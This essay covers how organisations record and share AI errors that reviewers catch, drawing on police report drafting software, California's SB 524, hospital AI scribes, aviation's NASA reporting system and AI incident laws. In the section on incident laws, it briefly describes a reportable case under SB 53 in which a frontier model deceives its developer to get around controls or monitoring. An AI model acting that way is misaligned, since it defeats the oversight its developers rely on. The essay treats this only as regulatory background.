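Some errors in AI-drafted police reports are easier to catch than others. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) retells how report-writing software in Heber City, Utah, wrote that an officer had turned into a frog because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, describes a subtler error: a suspect may say "yeah" only to show that they are listening, and a draft could present it as agreement or even a confession. EFF investigated Axon's Draft One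 through public records and the company's manuals and published its findings in July 2025.

EFF found that the police-report software Draft One didn't save its first draft or any later versions. Officers copied the finished text into the police report, and the draft was lost when they closed the window. A supervisor who later found a false confession in a report couldn't tell whether the software or the officer had written it. If the officer had caught and deleted one, the supervisor would have no way to know it had been there.

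At a roundtable about the product, someone asked Axon's senior product manager for generative AI whether anyone could later see which parts the software had written. He replied that Axon didn't store the original draft and that this was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police customers and attorneys' offices. Disclosure here means giving material to the other side in a case. His remark is unusually direct evidence of a legal motive, though one manager's remark doesn't show how Axon reached the decision.

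Axon later gave a different explanation, telling Ars Technica in a statement that Draft One mirrors the existing process, in which "only the final, approved report is saved and discoverable" (printed in full in Belanger, 2025, *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*). Another Axon employee had made a similar point at the roundtable, saying that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version.

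That is a fair defense of deleting the officer's own intermediate edits. It is weaker for deleting the first draft, which somebody else's software generated. A report that an officer types from scratch has no earlier text from another source to compare it with.

Axon also pointed to its audit trail, which records each use of Draft One. EFF objected that the trail showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed for it, but not what the officer had changed. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they couldn't list their reports written with Draft One. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida required a line in each such report disclosing the use of AI, so it was able to find more than 3,000 by searching for the words "draft one". Axon has since added usage reports that agencies can export.

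Lawyers outside policing also warn about AI records. *Your AI Prompts Aren't Thinking* (Cox, 2026) describes a manager who pastes internal emails and a draft legal assessment into a consumer chatbot, asks about the company's legal risk and then forwards the answer. An opponent in a lawsuit may ask for all of it. A correction log could be similarly awkward, since it lists errors the company knew its software had made. Some companies may avoid keeping one for this reason, but Cox's example is about careless use of a chatbot and is not evidence that they do.

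A fixed deletion schedule is a better response to legal risk than keeping nothing. The organization decides in advance how long to keep each type of record, applies the rule to both flattering and embarrassing entries, and stops deleting when it expects a lawsuit. This takes lawyers' time. Some of the surviving records will hurt the organization in court, but others may help, because a log of caught errors is evidence that the reviewers were checking.

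### What California now makes police keep

*California SB 524*, in force since January 1, 2026, requires police agencies to keep the first AI draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and which footage it worked from. The report must disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The bill's author argued in *Governor Signs Bill Requiring Law Enforcement to Disclose Use of AI* (Office of Senator Jesse Arreguín) that AI often invents things and that a police report can influence whether someone loses their freedom.

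The original bill would have made agencies keep every draft and interim version, according to PORAC, a police lobbying group. PORAC said this would have "created broad liability" and burdened short-staffed forces, according to KVPR's *New state law requires additional safeguards when police use generative AI* (2025). Lawmakers narrowed the bill. The narrower rule loses fairly little near-miss data, because the first draft and the final report together show most of what an officer corrected. But if an officer has the software write the draft again, the agency needn't keep the second version, which might have shown that the software interprets the same audio differently each time.

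When the governor signed the bill, EFF pointed out that Draft One's users would have to preserve the drafts themselves or stop using the product unless Axon changed it. Axon announced a setting, due in December 2025, that retains the original draft. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), revised in March, the setting is off by default to avoid storing drafts before an agency has updated its own rules.

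| Record | Does SB 524 require it? | Does Draft One keep it with the setting on? |
|---|---|---|
| First AI draft | Yes | Yes |
| Who used the AI, and on which footage | Yes | Yes |
| Details the officer gave the software before it wrote the draft | No | No, only the fact that the officer gave some |
| Versions between the first draft and the final report | No | No |
| Why the officer changed something | No | No |

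An agency that keeps the first draft and the final report can compare them to build a correction log, though SB 524 doesn't require it to. Extra details that officers speak or type for Draft One to work into the narrative can make the comparison harder. If the draft then names the wrong street, nobody can tell whether the software mistranscribed the recording or the officer gave it the wrong name.

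Two optional safeguards also limit what can be learned from the drafts. An agency can make officers change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words before they submit a report, and moving words around counts. An officer with an accurate draft then has to make pointless edits, which are mixed in with real corrections when the draft is compared with the submitted report. The other safeguard inserts absurd sentences, such as one about a spy network of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. These sentences are a kind of seeded error, but they can't measure how often officers catch real errors, because they are far easier to spot than a wrong license plate and the software stops any that the officer misses.

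An agency can also break the law by choosing the wrong deletion setting. One option deletes drafts along with the footage they came from. An agency that keeps footage for two years and reports for ten would lose each draft eight years too early. Axon advises agencies in that position to leave the option off and keep the drafts indefinitely.

California's police agencies prepared for the law in different ways. Fresno's police department told KVPR that it was working with its vendor on how to store first drafts. The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department summarized the new duties for staff in *Law Enforcement Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) and told them to expect further policy. The San Diego Police Department didn't allow generative AI for police reports but still had to issue a policy, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). All three accounts date from before the law took effect,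 so they are evidence of preparation, not compliance.

Other places require less or refuse AI reports altogether. Utah requires a disclaimer and the officer's confirmation that they checked the report, according to EFF's review of 2025. SB 524 went further by requiring agencies to keep the draft. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, don't accept police narratives written with AI. *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (Grigg, 2026) reported in November that prosecutors in Maricopa County, Arizona, had emailed police agencies about AI disclosures.

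### When the supplier holds the corrections

In June 2025, a few weeks before EFF published its investigation, Axon described a program for learning from officers' edits to Draft One's reports. According to Axon's *FAQ* (2025), a language model compares each draft with the submitted report and summarizes what the officer corrected, deleted or added. Axon says the purpose is to measure Draft One's accuracy. It can keep the summaries for up to seven years unless the police agency asks it to delete them sooner. Axon evidently saw the value of correction data at a time when its customers couldn't retrieve the drafts.

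The summaries would make poor near-miss records, though. Axon's sample summary reads "Addition of evidence and chain of custody to document weapon." A reader learns that the officer added something about a weapon, but not whether the AI had left out something audible on the recording. The sample also replaces the word "black" in a suspect's description with a placeholder, so summaries like this wouldn't reveal whether Draft One got suspects' race wrong.

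A second program, described in Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* (undated), learns an agency's style preferences from pairs of drafts and final reports. Axon deletes the pairs within six hours and keeps only rules that hold in more than 60% of them. This is sensible for learning style, and details of a single case are unlikely to survive. But the filter also discards rare corrections, even when they fix serious errors. If Draft One drops the word "not" from 1% of its drafts, that pattern will fall far below the 60% threshold, while a preference for "vehicle" over "car" could easily pass it.

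Suppliers may also have data on basic use that their customers lack. In 2024, police in Frederick, Colorado, struggled to find their Draft One reports for a journalist until Axon, which tracked them internally, exported the data. In the California scribe pilot, the figures on physicians' edits came from the vendor. The idea that suppliers withhold such data to protect sales remains conjecture.

SB 524 bars a supplier from selling or sharing police data for its own ends, but lets it use the data to fix problems, reduce bias and improve accuracy. The supplier doesn't have to tell the agency what it learns. An agency could require this in the contract, along with a right to export both versions of every report, but it would probably pay more and would then hold records that an opponent might demand. Some agencies may prefer to leave the corrections with the supplier to avoid holding such records,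 though nobody has documented this.

Contracts can also give suppliers less reason to build software that records errors, by making the customer liable for them. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani of the American hospital group MedStar Health says that makers of electronic health records typically have clauses that leave hospitals liable. He sees the same happening with AI and wants suppliers to share responsibility.

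### Why agreeing can be easier than overriding

Some disagreements with an AI never enter a log because the person decides not to override it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026), an article in the medical journal *The BMJ*, gives the example of a doctor who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. To override the tool, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the tool turns out to be right, the delay may harm the patient and the doctor may be liable.

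Going along with the tool could mean an unnecessary biopsy, but it probably takes less explaining. A doctor who gives in to avoid the paperwork leaves a record of agreement, and anyone who reads the log later will count it in the tool's favor. Better storage can't solve this problem, because the doctor's disagreement was never recorded. The thyroid case is hypothetical, and the argument is based on how liability works, not on counts of lawsuits or of doctors who gave in.

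Police in Lafayette provided more direct evidence that correcting AI output can take a lot of time. They spent seven months testing Form One, a simpler Axon product that fills in names and addresses on forms. In emails that Forbes obtained through a public records request and Techdirt quoted, one officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds by hand now took three minutes because there were so many errors. According to other emails, the software got names and license plates wrong even when they were clear in the footage. Axon replied that Lafayette had early access to the tool, implying that the finished version would be better.

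An officer who already spends six times as long on a form is unlikely to fill in another one about each mistake. If the software required it, officers might enter filler, as the Riyadh doctors did when they typed "CCCC" into a comment box. The emails are a kind of accidental correction log. They show fairly well what annoyed the officers, but a complaint that the tool gets plates wrong is little use to someone who needs the plate, the recording and the draft.

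One remedy is to ask people for reasons when they agree with the AI as well as when they override it. Suppose a doctor gets 100 recommendations and overrides 10. If the software asks about every override and a random 10 of the 90 acceptances, the doctor can no longer be sure of avoiding the question by agreeing. This doubles the number of questions, and accepting is still quicker on average. It would also help if hospitals let doctors give a short reason, such as "cyst on ultrasound", instead of a full defense.

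### Fear of blame and of being watched

A log that shows how an AI system fails also shows how each reviewer works. EFF wanted police to keep drafts partly to find out whether officers were "reflexively rubber-stamping" them. Axon's usage reports already list how many drafts each user generates and submits. If the drafts were kept too, a supervisor could see that one officer changes almost nothing, which might look careless, and that another rewrites everything, which might look slow.

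The evidence that staff resist this is thin, though it would be natural for them to. PORAC objected to the original bill because of the burden and liability for police agencies. An administrator at the Frederick police came closer to expressing fear in an email to Axon after a request for records about AI reports: "We love having new toys until the public gets wind of them." The email shows discomfort with publicity in one small department, but it isn't evidence that anyone there deleted or avoided creating a record.

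Stored drafts can also benefit staff. EFF worries that an officer whose testimony contradicts their report could blame the AI. A stored draft would expose that excuse if it were false. It would also protect an honest officer whom a defense lawyer accuses of inventing a detail that the software added.

The case against keeping such logs is stronger if managers use them for discipline. Reviewers who expect punishment can discard a bad draft and write their own text, or accept a small error rather than add to their count of changes. The log would then miss some of the cases it was meant to collect. An organization can replace names with codes and give the key to someone outside the reviewers' chain of command, with an exception for deliberate falsification. An analyst can still see that one person made the same edit thirty times. But a manager can't quickly find the reviewer who approves everything,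 and more errors may get through in the meantime. Without legal protection for the log, a court might also order the organization to hand over the key.

### No place for AI in incident reports

The gap in hospitals' incident systems is better documented, because people who run AI safety programs have described it. Nicoleta Economou leads AI evaluation and governance at Duke Health in North Carolina, which manages more than 100 algorithms. Healthcare Innovation reported in March 2026 that she told a meeting there is "still no standard way to consistently detect when AI contributed" to a safety event or near-miss. Patients and staff may not know that AI was involved.

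Suppose a pharmacist stops a wrong dose that came from an AI-drafted note. The pharmacist correctly reports a medication error, and the hospital files the report with all the others. If the same software makes the same mistake on five wards, the hospital may have five reports with nothing in them to show that the errors are connected.

Duke is adding a flag to its safety reporting system so staff can indicate that an algorithm was involved. It has also opened an inbox for other AI problems and brings clinicians who understand AI into the reviews. MedStar already lets staff flag AI in its reports, but Ratwani called this "a weak solution" because people often blame something else for a problem that AI caused. Clinics also couldn't expect staff to report every error an AI scribe makes, since Ratwani said MedStar's evaluations found multiple errors in each patient encounter.

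A hospital could have software set the flag instead, since the records system can store which notes began as AI drafts. The line of text that made Palm Beach's reports searchable served much the same purpose. But connecting the scribe, the patient record and the incident system would cost money, and the flag would often be irrelevant. If 80% of notes start as AI drafts, roughly 80% of the incidents that involve a note would carry the flag even if AI caused none of them, so somebody would still have to compare the draft with the recording to check whether the AI had made an error.

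### When deleting is the better choice

Saving storage space is a poor reason to delete text. A 500-word draft takes up about 3 kilobytes, so a million of them would fit on a cheap memory stick. Audio takes up more space, but still not much. At a common compression rate for speech, a 15-minute visit takes up about 4 megabytes, and recordings of all 7,545 visits in the California pilot would fit on an ordinary phone. Privacy is a more plausible and a better reason to delete recordings.

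AI drafts can contain private information that doesn't belong in the record. One of the Irvine drafts included a chemotherapy order for a different patient. When the doctor deletes the order, it no longer appears in the signed note, but a correction log that stores the whole draft still contains it. If someone steals the log, both patients' private information is exposed.

Keeping complete drafts for a limited time reduces that risk. A hospital that produces 10,000 AI drafts a month would hold 840,000 of them if it kept each for seven years, and 30,000 if it kept each for three months. Reviewers could sort the entries within the three months and keep only confirmed near-misses and a small random sample for longer, with names removed. But nobody could then trace an error in a deleted draft if it surfaced later, as the invented citations in the Tobosaru case did. Removing names also doesn't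 fully protect people. Axon's example of a cleaned text still mentions that a man lives with "his now ex-wife", which a neighbor might recognize.

In court, a draft can be mistaken for testimony. Suppose Draft One turns a suspect's "yeah" into a confession, and the officer deletes the confession after checking the recording. A prosecutor who later finds the draft could argue that the suspect did confess. In another case, a defense lawyer could present a deleted sentence as the officer's first account and argue that the officer changed their story.

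SB 524 deals with part of this by providing that a draft is not an officer's statement, but a juror who has read a false confession in a draft may not forget it. The recording is the best way to show that the draft was wrong. SB 524 requires agencies to identify the footage but not to keep it as long as the draft, so an agency could delete the footage while it still has a draft containing a false confession.

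Keeping years of video would be expensive, but Draft One uses only the audio, and an hour of compressed speech takes up about 15 megabytes. An agency could delete the video and keep the audio with the draft. The audio would let it check what the software got wrong, but not whether an officer was right to add visual details, such as a threatening gesture by the suspect.

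## Sharing caught errors between organizations

An organization that keeps good records of the AI errors it catches can improve its own prompts and checks. But if the fault is in the AI system itself, every other customer using that system has it too.

Suppose 50 clinics use the same AI scribe and each produces 1,000 notes a month. The scribe drops the word "no" from a test result once in 10,000 notes, and doctors catch 60% of these errors. Each clinic then makes one such catch about every 17 months, which looks like a fluke. Together, the clinics catch three of these errors a month and miss another two. If they pooled their catches, they could see the pattern within weeks and tell every doctor what to look for.

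Sharing caught errors helps less when the fault is specific to one customer, such as a badly written local prompt, but many faults probably affect several customers. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Medical Scribe Software Raises Safety Concerns Amid Regulatory Rollback Proposals* (2026), Kaiser Permanente clinicians in Oakland, California, report that Abridge's software often produces inaccurate notes that they have to correct. Abridge's other customers could use those corrections if they knew what the errors were.

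The supplier could pool reports of caught errors, since it deals with every customer, but it may not want to publicize its product's faults. It also can't rely on its own monitoring to find them all. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Why nobody wants to report first

The organization that reports a catch pays for the report, and the others benefit. Say it costs a clinic $500 to write up the dropped "no" and have a lawyer read the report, and the warning is worth $100 to each of the other 49 clinics. The report is worth $4,900 to the other clinics, but the clinic that files it is $500 worse off. If all 50 clinics filed one report each, every clinic would come out $4,400 ahead, but any one of them could save $500 by reading the others' reports and filing none.

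Fear may discourage reporting more than the effort involved does. Wei and Heim found that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and liability as reasons for not reporting. A sharing scheme therefore has to make reporting both easy and safe, as American aviation has done for fifty years.

### How a report moves through aviation's system

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, did not share the incident outside the company. Six weeks later, the crew of TWA Flight 514 made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

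The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program in 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licenses, so it arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, to receive the reports instead. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

Suppose a first officer sets the wrong altitude on the autopilot. The captain notices, but the aircraft has already dropped 400 feet below its assigned altitude, which breaks a rule. The first officer files a report online or by post. An ID strip at the top has their name and contact details.

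Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen the report within five working days. If it describes a crime or an accident, NASA leaves the names on it and passes it on. Reports of crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes.

This report describes neither an accident nor a crime, so NASA removes the names of the people in it. It also removes company names (NASA, 2021). Before that, an analyst may phone the first officer with questions. NASA then stamps the ID strip with the date, returns it and keeps no copy. It destroys the original report after the analysis.

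The FAA has promised not to ask NASA for these reports, or to use them against anyone except in cases of crimes and accidents. It may still learn about the altitude error from another source, such as radar. The first officer can then produce the stamped strip as proof of having reported. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the license if:

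- the violation was inadvertent;
- it involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation in the previous five years;
- the person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

These promises cover the FAA's own penalties. They don't stop an airline from disciplining the first officer.

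NASA gives every report a broad category, but it fully analyzes only some and adds those to the public database. It also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons and sends alerts to whoever can fix a hazard. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative of the airport replied that staff would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway.

Pilots and others filed 106,087 reports with ASRS in 2023, so the protection evidently persuades people to report. But copying the design has not always been enough to attract participants. NASA runs a similar scheme for American railroads, and Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies had joined by 2022, and that some later left because they thought it ineffective. A pilot can report to ASRS without the airline's approval, but an AI scheme that depends on hospitals or law firms signing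 up could easily have the same low participation as the railroad scheme.

### Legal privilege for hospital reports

American hospitals have a different kind of protection. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, they can send reports of errors and near-misses to a *patient safety organization* (PSO), a federally listed body that analyzes reports from many providers. Those reports are then *privileged*, which means a patient who sues the hospital normally can't obtain them or use them as evidence. The exceptions are narrow and include some criminal cases. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if their reports were protected this way.

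The privilege doesn't cover the medical record, or anything else the hospital keeps separately from its PSO reporting. A court can still see the signed note from an AI scribe, and probably the stored draft if the hospital keeps it for ordinary purposes. A reviewer's analysis of what went wrong can be privileged if the hospital prepares it for the PSO. But the law limits who may see that analysis, so the hospital may need to give the supplier a separate account with identities removed. The hospital should settle this with its lawyers before it starts a correction log.

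Patient safety organizations (PSOs) can send de-identified records to a national database using a template called the Common Formats. The template covers near-misses and allows like-for-like comparisons, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which runs the program. According to AHRQ's *NPSD Dashboards*, the first public figures, in 2019, drew on 1.1 million records from only about 15% of PSOs. The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) later recommended clearer cybersecurity protections and limits on how others may use the data.

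### Are AI errors reaching these channels?

There is little sign that organizations share the AI errors they catch with each other. In 2024 the federal government planned a program with patient safety organizations to identify and record clinical errors caused by AI, as described in AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program*. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the program in January 2025.

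Pennsylvania's state reporting system receives more than 300,000 reports a year. The state's Patient Safety Authority (2025) looked for AI in a limited sample of them and found very few that named it as a cause. In most of the reports that mentioned AI, the software had detected or prevented a problem, for instance by spotting something on a scan that a person had missed. As at Duke Health, staff may not know that AI was involved. The authority now asks them to write "AI" and the name of the software in the report.

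In August 2026 the patient safety nonprofit ECRI opened a channel for reporting AI errors, explicitly including those caught before they reached a patient. It also surveyed 124 people, mostly in quality, safety and risk roles. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. These are percentages of respondents, so they can't be read as error rates for AI outputs. The large "unsure" group suggests that many hospitals couldn't report the errors they catch even if they wanted to.

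ECRI's new AI reporting channel is confidential, but confidentiality alone doesn't make a report legally privileged. ECRI also runs a patient safety organization (PSO), and HIT Consultant describes the AI channel as operating alongside it. A hospital that wants legal privilege for its reports should check which of the two it is using.

Other bodies encourage reporting without requiring it. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. It advises hospitals to record AI near-misses in their incident systems and share them, with identities removed, through a PSO or another independent body. The Joint Commission has since launched an AI certification. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* lists the certification's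 five areas, which don't explicitly include outside reporting, though monitoring could cover it.

Medicare, the federal insurance program, lets doctors earn credit in a payment scheme for adding an AI field to their safety reports. The field has to cover near-misses. According to MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, "AI" includes any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. That would include hospital alerts that run on fixed rules, but might exclude an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

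Outside medicine, the 2024 generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) similarly recommends that organizations have procedures to record and track errors, near-misses and negative impacts. The profile is voluntary, and an organization could follow that recommendation without sharing its records.

### Proposals for an AI version

In 2023, Shrishak proposed an aviation model for AI, under which reports would be voluntary, confidential and free of punishment. Shrishak wanted near-misses in particular because they show how someone prevented a serious incident, which a list of disasters can't show.

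Wei and Heim are less sure that the model would transfer. They compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Few systems worked well both for learning from errors and for holding people responsible for them, because the people who know most about an error are less likely to report it if they might be fined. They therefore suggest that each goal may need its own system.

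AI companies compete hard and are reluctant to share technical details. AI also has almost no labor unions, which help run some FAA reporting programs other than the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). ASRS deals with one industry, while harm from a general-purpose model can appear in a hospital, a court or a bank. These are good reasons to begin with a single field such as medicine, where patient safety organizations (PSOs) already exist.

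Tsipursky's 2026 opinion piece *AI near misses* calls for a public register in Australia, run by the country's planned AI Safety Institute and starting with government agencies and high-impact systems. Regulators would receive full confidential reports, and the public would see summaries. Organizations that report promptly and fix the problem would get credit, and those that hide a known failure would face tougher consequences.

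That combines learning with punishment, which Wei and Heim found to be rare. It could still work if it punishes only concealment, much as the FAA's waiver rewards prompt reporting. Tsipursky's definition of a near-miss is also loose, since it includes cases where something prevented "the full harm". A benefits system that wrongly cut off 50 people before staff stopped it would qualify, although those 50 had already lost money.

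### What the incident laws require

Current laws on AI incidents hardly reach caught errors, as the definitions that Sidhu and colleagues quote make clear.

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one that "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Suppliers have between 2 and 15 days to report, depending on the result. A wrong dose that a doctor corrects in an AI's draft leads to none of these. The clause on rights is the least clear, because a hiring tool that rejects applicants for their ethnicity may breach such a duty even if the employer reverses the rejections a day later.

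California's SB 53 applies to developers of *frontier models*, the most powerful AI models. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident", and three of them require death, injury or other harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same definition.

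| Event | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Reportable under SB 53 and the RAISE Act? |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor deletes a wrong dose from an AI draft | No | No |
| A high-risk AI system recommends a wrong dose and the patient dies | Yes | No, unless it was part of a catastrophe or the developer had lost control of a frontier model |
| A developer finds that its frontier model has deceived it to avoid monitoring, before any harm | No | Yes, if this materially increased the risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it |

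Among these laws, the provision in the last row comes closest to requiring near-miss reports, and it applies to a handful of developers. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim had counted only two other places with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI, China and South Korea. China requires AI services to give users a way to report problems. A user could report a caught error that way, but only to the company.

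Compulsory near-miss reporting, which some researchers want, would be hard to enforce because a doctor who deletes a wrong line and says nothing usually leaves no evidence of a failure to report. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, proposes compulsory reports for specified incidents, with voluntary and public reporting for the rest. Caught errors fit best in the voluntary part.

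### Too many reports, uneven counts and no repairs

Trivial reports could overwhelm a shared system. ASRS can handle about 400 reports per working day because analysts screen them quickly and study only some in depth. It has issued about one alert for every 280 reports. AI errors could produce far more reports. If 10,000 doctors caught potentially serious errors at the rate in the California scribe pilot, they would catch about 770,000 a year, seven times the number of reports ASRS received in 2023.

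Tsipursky proposes leaving out minor errors and accepting only those that recur, threaten an important right or service, affect many people or expose a serious weakness. In the example of the 50 clinics, though, no clinic sees the dropped "no" often enough to call it recurring, so a strict recurrence test would exclude a pattern that sharing could reveal. A better rule is to accept any error that could have caused serious harm, even if it was caught only once, and to combine milder errors that follow the same pattern into one report.

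The numbers of reports also can't be compared, even after screening. ASRS received 39% fewer reports in 2020 than in 2019, mainly because the pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic. The reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the reports for statistically valid data. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare left out incidents and produced data that couldn't be compared.

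Common definitions would make report counts slightly more comparable, but a hospital with careful reviewers would still report more errors than one with careless reviewers. The receiving body should therefore publish descriptions of failures and never rank hospitals or products by number of reports. Ten reports of the word "no" being dropped from a note are enough to start looking for the cause, even if nobody knows the total number of notes.

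The hardest objection to answer is that organizations can report problems instead of fixing them. NASA acknowledges that ASRS has no authority to correct anything itself. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there more than 15,000 times in about three years. The data existed before the crash, but the helicopter route had stayed open. Almost two years after the crash, Daleo (2026) reported in *New Report Highlights Continued Aviation Safety Concerns at Reagan National* that a new examination had found that hazardous gaps remained.

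A reporting system can't force a supplier to repair its software, but it can show the public when the supplier hasn't acted. Tsipursky would have each public entry state what the organization changed, whether the system is still in use and whether the failure happened again. The receiving body could also send each confirmed pattern to the supplier, set a deadline for a reply and publish the reply or the lack of one. That would put some pressure on a supplier that wants to keep its customers. It isn't enough when a fault is dangerous, so a regulator that can order a repair should get the same report.

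### A minimum shared record

A shared record can be much shorter than an organization's internal record, because other customers need only the pattern of the failure. The entry below uses the methotrexate case from Mui and colleagues, with invented details about the catch and what followed.

| Field | Shared entry | What stays inside the organization |
|---|---|---|
| Product and version | Claude Opus 4.7, set up as a clinical assistant | User accounts |
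| Task | Refill for a patient new to the practice | Age, diagnosis and date of visit |
| Failure | Outside records gave no schedule for methotrexate, and the AI system repeated an unsafe daily dose from the pill bottle | The patient's records and the full output |
| Possible harm | Fatal overdose | Anything else about the patient's health |
| How someone caught it | Doctor read the frequency before signing; a pharmacist's check was still to come | Names of the staff |
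| Count | One catch in three months, among about 2,000 refills | The individual log entries |
| Response | A software rule now checks the frequency of every methotrexate prescription; the supplier has not replied | Letters and legal advice |

The public entry that Tsipursky proposes has most of these fields but not the product's name or version. Without those two details, another customer can't tell whether the warning applies. ASRS removes the names of airlines but evidently keeps the type of aircraft, since NASA has searched its reports for a particular fault in Boeing 737s. An AI register could likewise leave out the hospital's name while identifying the software. Suppliers may object to this, and customers should check that their contracts allow it.

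The details of a case can identify a patient even without a name, so whoever writes the entry should describe the failure in general terms. They can name a common drug such as methotrexate, but should replace the name of a rare one with a description such as "a drug that patients take weekly."

The receiving body will sometimes need to ask the reporter questions, as NASA's analysts do. It can keep the reporter's contact details until it has the answers, then send the reporter a receipt number and delete the details. The hospital can use that number to add an entry if the same error comes back after an update.
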